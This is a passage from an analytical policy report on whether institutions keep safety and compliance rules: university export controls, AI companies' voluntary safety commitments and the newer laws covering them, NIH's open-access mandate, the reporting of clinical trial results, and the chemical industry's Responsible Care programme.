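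Princeton's fine was about an eighth of the average amount COGR's larger members expected to spend in one year on a single set of disclosure rules. Fines of that size can't explain why universities employ export control officers. Losing the right to export would be more serious for a university with laboratories around the world, and individual researchers can go to prison. In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years for giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. The university's export control officer had warned him, and prosecutors didn't charge the university.

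Companies seem to face heavier penalties. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California firm that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Its suspended penalty was $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, while Massachusetts Lowell's was about half the value of the goods it exported. But the cases are 13 years apart, and the company committed 18 violations while the university committed two, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect favouritism towards universities.

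Enforcement has become much tougher since 2024. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. A few large cases account for much of the total, including a $95 million penalty for Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty for Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. A university that ships research organisms such as fruit flies may reasonably doubt that penalties against chip-industry companies are a good guide to its own risk.

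### Penalties, guidance or size?

All nine universities in GAO's review faced the same laws and the same maximum penalties, so those penalties can't explain why some had audits and others didn't. Size is a better predictor, but large universities usually have more compliance staff, more controlled research and more reason to expect an investigation, and nine cases are too few to separate these influences. The websites of small public and small private universities also differ, which suggests that something besides size matters.

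Some evidence suggests that universities comply more when the law requires it. All nine universities had systems for keeping records, which the law requires, while only five fully met the recommendations on audits, risk assessments or manuals. However, keeping records is easier than auditing a campus, and all nine had procedures for reporting violations even though disclosure is generally voluntary.

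The effect of guidance is just as uncertain. Commerce produced a brochure for universities in 2021, and State added university examples to its guidelines in 2022, but GAO doesn't appear to have returned to the nine universities to see whether the gaps had closed. Penalties have since risen while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If penalties matter more than guidance, compliance should be improving, but nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check.

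Training could provide a better test. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Export Compliance Self-Disclosure Note for Academia* reports that White House guidelines now call for federally funded researchers to take export control training. NIH's research security rule includes such training but applies only above its $50 million funding threshold. Researchers could compare universities just above and just below the threshold. If those above it improved their training but not their audits, which the rule doesn't mention, the funding condition would be the most likely cause.

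Japan's ministries have surveyed universities about their internal export control rules, and repeated surveys could show whether small universities catch up as guidance improves or only after the law tightens. In September 2021, the European Commission published non-binding compliance guidance for research organisations, which left penalties to member states. The EU's revised export control law took effect the same month, so any later rise in uptake would be hard to attribute to the guidance alone.

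## Do AI companies keep their safety commitments?

Most of AI developers' safety commitments have been voluntary, unlike the export controls that bind universities by law. Since 2023, the leading companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, publish rules for handling risky models and, most recently, hire outside auditors. For much of that time, no regulator could punish a company for breaking these promises.

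Supporters of self-governance think a public promise binds a company because journalists, customers and its own staff can hold the company to it, and breaking it invites stricter laws. Critics reply that a company can change a promise it wrote itself. Google and Microsoft could hardly blame a lack of money if they broke a promise, but even a rich company may not know how to measure some of the dangers it has promised to measure.

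### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

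*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers used only evidence that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

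The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480, or about a quarter. If they had scored by coin toss, they would have disagreed on about half, so the indicators left a lot of room for judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the commitments' vague wording.

The average company scored about 53%. The published paper's abstract gives 54%, and an earlier version gave 52%.

| Joined | Scores | Average |
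|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Adobe's score is an inference. The paper's text lists it as 36.7%, but the paper's averages are correct only if one of the September signers scored about 13 points higher than listed. Adobe's place in the ranking suggests that Adobe was that signer.

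Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. One passage gives the average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no full marks it couldn't exceed 21%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%, but some earned those points only because they didn't make models that generate either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

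### Why silence counted as failure

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. The companies never promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting. They also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, since that could help a thief. The 17% average may therefore understate compliance considerably.

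Some of the promises also didn't suit some of the companies. Several signers hardly developed models of their own, and Meta released the weights of its main models, so these companies had less to protect. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a signer whose models never became that powerful could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. Wang and colleagues still scored every company on its flagship model.

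They defend their approach by arguing that companies that make public promises should show how they kept them. At least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without helping anyone steal their model weights.

The scoring was generous in other ways. One constructive step could earn a point even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, pointed out that the promise to reward people for finding flaws was very loose. A company could arguably keep it with a scheme that excluded many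 problems with its models.

A company's failure to disclose information is easiest to interpret for the public reporting commitment, because the company promised to publish. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of the seven indicators for that commitment, which covered its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

The study has no baseline, so it can't show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that many of the promises covered work the companies were already likely to do. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia clearly indicated that they would. Most of the signers passed up an easy chance to reaffirm their commitments when the administration that had requested them was about to leave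 office, though declining to answer a journalist doesn't break a commitment.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In extreme cases, each agreed not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. Each also promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check that promise more easily than most of the 2023 promises because it required a public document by a set date.

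METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the count closest to the deadline. In March 2025, it listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 eventual signers (60%), including one from xAI that was still a draft.

The deadline seems to have mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that at least 12 companies have frameworks and that over half of these were announced in 2025. Since the 12 frameworks METR counted all existed by March, at least seven of them probably appeared between January and March of that year.

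The number stopped growing after the deadline, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted 12 in December 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signers had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight signers without a proper framework included all three Chinese signers, but also five companies from elsewhere.

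The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still hadn't published a framework by June 2026. There doesn't seem to be a newer count of all 20 signers.

The 60% figure probably understates coverage among the signers, because the 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models were the most advanced. But the figure leaves out companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models people around the world can download.

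### What the frameworks commit companies to

Many of the published frameworks place few limits on what the company can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%.

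The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Many don't make clear who can stop a release. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

The criteria are demanding for a young industry that, unlike aviation, hasn't had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored what the documents promised, not what the companies did, so a cautious company with a short framework would score badly. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to its framework if the framework doesn't say what would count as breaking it.

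Implementation is harder to check. Two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks' policies and safeguards into practice. The institute listed implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It couldn't verify what companies told it.

### Looser promises in longer documents

Of all safety promises, a promise to stop puts a developer at the greatest competitive disadvantage, because its rivals may carry on. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced several binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it didn't promise to follow if others didn't.

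Some of the companies cited competition to justify the change. Like the two DNA suppliers, a developer that acts alone can lose business to a less careful rival. But the companies already had competitors when they made the original promises. The institute's reviewers accused them of changing the standards they had agreed to meet. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

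Other parts of the frameworks became stricter or more detailed. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits.

The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, then five more in 2026. Frequent revision may mean a company is learning, and a policy written before anyone had seen the latest models should change. But Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell learning from backsliding.

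The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top companies rank in a similar order in Wang and colleagues' study, but both rankings depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly measure how far companies agree with the institute and cooperate with it.

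### When law arrived

Three sets of rules now give some of these promises legal force.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Developers that sign, though the EU AI Act binds the others too | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Safety framework | Signers give it to the EU's AI Office | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
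| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Status | The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and it rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking despite its refusal. Refusing to sign is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work a company does. Mistral's signature is also weak evidence of its safety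 work, because companies needn't publish the frameworks they submit to the AI Office.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty by including it there. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods. The dispute was over the wording of a document that OpenAI had written and could revise. There doesn't seem to have been a public fine yet under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models, so companies still don't know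 how strictly regulators will read their frameworks.

The law may have encouraged AI companies to publish fuller safety frameworks but also to weaken their commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all did the former as the American and European deadlines approached, as supporters of mandatory rules would expect. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to make them vague, and the four companies that weakened their pause pledges did so in the same period. Competition could explain the weaker pledges equally well, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

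Incident reporting shows clearer signs of change. Anthropic now has a compliance document describing how it will report serious incidents to the authorities under the Californian and EU laws. OpenAI said in the institute's survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, but SB 53 requires it to report critical incidents regardless.

A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing. If the day-care experiment in Haifa is any guide, a company might treat it as the price of breaking the rules. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

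The American government can also act without any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, days after its public release. Neither Anthropic's safety framework nor its pledges to governments gave officials that power.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The Trump administration obtained its own promises on 29 September 2026, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but didn't sign it.

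The accord's signers promised four layers of control, including internal checks, outside audits and supervision by their boards, but the accord had no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If the companies believe that, they have more reason to keep their promises.

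On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) both give the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
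| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

It should be clear within a few weeks whether the companies have hired auditors, but that will measure only adoption. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor who hasn't yet seen a model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also haven't publicly settled what the auditors may see, whether they can publish unfavourable findings or who should pay them.

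Six countries, including France and Canada, and a different group of ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

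| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All five companies made the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, but at least one company has not joined each of the three newer arrangements. Companies can choose the commitments that suit them. Meta, for example, joined the accord that its chief executive had drafted but neither of the European arrangements.

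### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and has let METR review some of them. These are among the few public reviews of a developer's self-assessment by an outsider with access to internal information.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, though METR didn't claim that the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself.

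According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but probably not twice as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

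The two "twice as fast" figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, and METR compared the models' recent progress with their progress in an earlier period. Research could also have sped up between August and October. Anthropic gave a different reason for its announcement, so the sequence doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind. Still, the episode shows that an outsider with access to a company's data can reach and publish a more worrying conclusion than the company's own.

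METR could do this only because Anthropic let it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's estimate.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted a similar check, joining Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. All four companies already had some of the higher scores in the ratings. If only the more careful companies invite reviewers, the reviews will provide little information about the rest.

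### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. They made this conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping under the same verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first.

Such a promise requires rivals to coordinate, which creates a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while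 OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and several people publicly supporting the same idea is quite different from a secret deal. The antitrust risk also depends on what companies agree to do. A shared test for dangerous abilities resembles the DNA suppliers' screening protocol, and courts usually consider safety standards on their merits. An agreement to release fewer or weaker products looks much more like the conduct antitrust law is meant to prevent.

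Because of antitrust law, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise AI companies against discussing a joint pause, even if they all sincerely wanted one. Companies might also exaggerate the antitrust risk to excuse doing nothing. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would remove most of the risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

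### What predicts which promises companies keep?

Five explanations are plausible, and the evidence for each has an obvious exception.

| Possible predictor | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all scored at least 67% on the 2023 promises | Apple came last, and the much smaller OpenAI and Anthropic came first |
| Customers | IBM, Salesforce, Cohere and Palantir sell mainly to organisations, and all scored below 55% | Anthropic also sells mainly to organisations, and scored 80% |
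| Date of joining | July 2023 signers averaged 69%, September signers 45% | Inflection joined in July and scored 37% |
| Cost of the promise | Weight security scored 17%, and four companies weakened their pause pledges | Educating the public is fairly cheap, and nobody earned the point for it |
| Ease of checking | At least seven frameworks probably appeared around the Seoul deadline | Eight signers missed a deadline that anyone could check |

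The date of joining can't matter much in itself. When scoring ended at the end of 2024, the September signers had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, only two months less than the July group. Apple is an exception, because it had only five months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the July signers' existing business better. The White House had first approached companies that built leading models, and those companies already did red-teaming and published reports on their models.

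Six of the seven July signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. These six had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is unlikely to be luck, because if scores had nothing to do with membership, the chance of six particular companies taking the top six places would be 1 in 8,008.

But 16 companies are far too few to show why those six did better, because the study has five possible predictors and only about three companies for each. The six all joined early, belonged to the same association, built some of the best-known models and faced the most press attention, which makes the effects of these factors hard to separate. Only Inflection joined early without belonging to the association, and it was a special case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

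The study can't test whether ease of checking matters, because Wang and colleagues counted only what outsiders could check. The Seoul promises offer a more useful comparison. Signers rushed to publish a document by a fixed date, but some later weakened the promise to stop, which had no date and would have cost them far more. The promise to publish was both easier to check and less costly, so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

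The 2026 accord offers a slightly better test. Microsoft and Amazon are similar to the signers in many ways but never agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December. If the six signers have auditors in January and those two don't, the promise probably made a difference. If all eight have auditors, a better explanation may be customers, insurers or the new laws.

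## What happens when audits, penalties or funding conditions are added?

To learn whether an audit or penalty changes compliance, it is more informative to follow the same institutions while one rule changes than to compare AI developers, universities and DNA suppliers. Those groups also differ in their budgets, the laws they face and how closely journalists watch them, so comparing them can't show whether the audit or penalty made the difference. Hardly anyone has studied research screening this way, so most of the evidence comes from studies of rules that required scientists to share their papers, sponsors to report drug trials, and factories to control their pollution.

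Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. If a funder introduces a penalty and a better website in the same month, any rise in compliance may be due to the website. A comparison group that didn't face the change makes the evidence stronger, especially if the two groups were chosen at random.

### NIH asks, requires and then withholds money

In May 2005 NIH asked the scientists it funded to put copies of their accepted papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. By the end of that year authors had deposited 1,636 of the roughly 43,000 papers covered, or just under 4%, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006). *Open access*, an article giving a commercial publisher's view, reports another 5,400 papers that some journals deposited automatically. If these were among the 43,000, the archive received about 16% of the papers NIH wanted.

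The same article cites a survey in which 85% of NIH-funded authors had at least heard of the request, though only 18% knew a lot or quite a lot about it. A fifth said they intended to submit their papers but hadn't got around to it. They were willing and probably able to comply, but nothing made the task urgent.

Congress then made deposit a condition of NIH funding for papers accepted from 7 April 2008. NIH (2009) reported collecting 19% of the papers it wanted, from all sources, during the voluntary period. In the first five months of the requirement, it estimated the monthly rate at 56%. The rate reached about 70% by the end of 2009 and 75% by early 2012.

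Other things also changed in 2008. In June NIH let lead researchers hand the whole task to co-authors and gave publishers more control over when papers became public. Some university libraries taught staff how to comply. But publishers could already deposit papers in bulk under the voluntary policy, and the rate had stayed low. The requirement probably prompted some of this help, since a library has little reason to run classes on a request that most authors ignore. Separate figures for April and May, before the June changes, would help show the requirement's own effect, but NIH gave only one estimate for the five months.

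The Scientist reported in November 2012 that NIH had enforced the requirement only loosely, if at all, for more than four years, so most of the rise in compliance happened without penalties. However, scientists had to give an archive number for each relevant paper when they applied for a grant or reported on one. Anyone reading the application could see if a number was missing, so the chance of detection was high even though the penalty was vague.

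In July 2013, NIH began delaying grant money for researchers who hadn't deposited their papers. NC State University explains to its staff that NIH usually releases the money for a long grant one year at a time, after the lead researcher sends in a progress report. NIH's software flags any paper in the report that the researcher hasn't deposited. NIH warned in December 2012 that it would delay the next year's money until the papers complied, according to a notice reproduced by the Association of Research Libraries. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, a review of Canadian multiple sclerosis research, gives the monthly submissions before and after the delays began.

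| Period | What NIH did | Papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Asked | 19% of those it wanted |
| April to August 2008 | Required | About 56% a month |
| Early 2012 | Required, with little enforcement | 75% |
| 2012 | The same | 5,158 a month |
| 2013 | Delayed grant payments from July | 7,931 a month |
| 2014 | Delayed grant payments | 7,057 a month |

The 54% jump between 2012 and 2013 overstates the lasting change. NIH had estimated that its grants produced about 80,000 papers a year, or 6,700 a month. The 2012 figure is 77% of that, close to the official rate. The 2013 figure is 119%, presumably because many scientists were clearing a backlog from earlier years, although the number of NIH-funded papers may also have grown since the estimate. Submissions in 2014 were lower, but still 37% above the 2012 level.

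Other funders provide a rough comparison. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* cites a study of 12 funders, which found that 90% of the 2016 papers supported by NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, which both require deposit in an archive, were free to read. Canada's main health research funder had an archive but didn't require scientists to use it, and 55% of its papers were free. The study counted papers that were free by any route, so the 90% can't be compared directly with NIH's earlier 75%. The funders with low rates had both weaker enforcement and less infrastructure, according to the study. This fits both the argument about means and the argument about compulsion.

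NIH has since tightened the rule again. NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* explains that papers accepted since 1 July 2025 can no longer stay behind a paywall for up to a year, and that authors can't rely on a publisher to submit the paper for them. If deposits fall, that will suggest the publishers' help had mattered more than the penalty.

The NIH figures are a good guide to the clerical side of research screening, such as filing an attestation, naming an official contact or completing a training course. They are a much weaker guide to whether a scientist who files an attestation has thought hard about the risk.

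### Stanford's ethics review

From 2020, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI withheld grants for AI research until the researchers had been through an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Researchers write a short statement on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A multidisciplinary panel reads the statement alongside the proposal, gives feedback and, if it has concerns, asks the researchers to rethink part of the plan.

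The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised possible harms to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use, and data that didn't represent the population. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

Stanford made funding conditional on review, so every funded project went through the process. This avoids the main weakness of Germany's ethics committees, which mostly wait for researchers to come to them and handle about 15 cases a year nationwide. Stanford's panel saw nearly three times as many at one university. The review also took place before researchers had collected data or hired anyone, when changes are easy to make.

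The 58% figure is much weaker evidence. The researchers described their own behaviour to colleagues who ran the review, and "influenced the design" could cover both dropping a dangerous experiment and adding a paragraph. There was no comparison group, and some researchers might have made the same changes after talking to a friend. Stanford could have tested this by asking outside experts to compare each proposal before and after review, without telling them which version was which.

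In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were exploring interest in extending the review to fields such as bioengineering and sustainability. No later study seems to have examined whether the reviewed projects did less harm, or whether researchers kept their promises to the panel after receiving the money. Researchers' willingness to go through the review again is still useful evidence, because compliance staff often warn that researchers will resent another layer of review.

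### Registering drug trials and reporting the results

In medicine, trial registration has been both a condition imposed by journals and a legal duty backed by large fines. It was meant to address the fact that some sponsors tested treatments on volunteers and then withheld unwelcome results. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, recall that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over trial results that linked its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal thoughts in children. If sponsors have to list each trial on a public register before it begins, outsiders can at least see which results are missing.

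US law already required sponsors to register some trials, but Sim and Detmer write that compliance had been incomplete. In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that hadn't been registered. From July 2005 new trials had to be on a register before the first patient joined, and sponsors had until 13 September 2005 to register older ones. Between May and October that year the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. By January 2012 it held 118,602 (Kirillova, 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*).

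Public anger over Paxil may explain part of the increase, but that scandal had broken a year earlier. Although the journals couldn't fine anybody, they controlled publication, which researchers wanted, and an editor could check for a registration number in seconds. The earlier law probably already required many of the sponsors who registered in 2005 to do so, which also suggests that it had been easy to ignore.

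Getting sponsors to publish results has been harder. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on the register within a year of finishing. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the Food and Drug Administration could not enforce this requirement until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines. The fines can exceed $10,000 a day.

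In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined the first 4,209 trials due to report under that rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few, as one would expect if experienced compliance staff make a difference.

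The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021. At $10,000 a day, a sponsor that was a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. A sponsor that put the chance of a fine at one in 1,000 would expect to lose $3,650, probably less than the cost of the staff time needed to prepare the results.

Even an unenforced law may have had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that British universities had listed on the American register. As of October 2020, about 90% of those past the one-year mark had no summary results there, and the study found that the US duty to report applied to only four of these 1,468 trials. In the *Lancet* study, where the law covered every trial, 36% lacked results. The two groups differ in other ways, however. Many of the *Lancet*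 trials belonged to drug companies, and British universities may have published their results elsewhere. A US court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to older trials, so more than four British trials were probably in violation.

The newest figures come from *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025. It covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017.

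| What the California trials did | Share |
|---|---|
| Registered before they began | 64% |
| Posted summary results on the register | 46% |
| Published results in a journal article | 69% |
| Reported results in any form within two years | 58% |
| Reported results in any form within five years | 81% |

These percentages aren't compliance rates, because the legal duty didn't apply to every trial and most of them finished before the 2016 rule took effect. They do show what researchers choose to do first. Posting the required table on a government website takes less work and is more useful, but more trials produced a journal article because only the article helps a researcher's career.

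In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) proposed audits, better data and holding individuals to account. He and his colleagues later built a public website that names sponsors with overdue results. It went online in early 2018, a few months before the compliance rate levelled off, so publicity alone hasn't been enough to bring full compliance, though it may have stopped the rate from falling.

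DeVito and colleagues needed sponsors' advance listings to identify 4,209 trials that were required to report results. The attestations under the 2026 pathogen policy could serve the same purpose for federally funded biology if the government published how many it receives and how many it checks.

### Responsible Care before and after certification

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with neither penalties nor outside checks, and members cleaned up no faster than other firms. King and Lenox, who studied 3,606 plants, also compared the industry before and after the programme started. They found that the industry as a whole began to improve faster after 1990, but members kept roughly their earlier pace. One interpretation they suggest is that the programme affected non-members more, by drawing the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to them.

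Economists later reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that from 1988 to 2001, plants owned by members of the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by other firms. But a related analysis of 1,867 firms over the same years found that the programme made accidents less likely.

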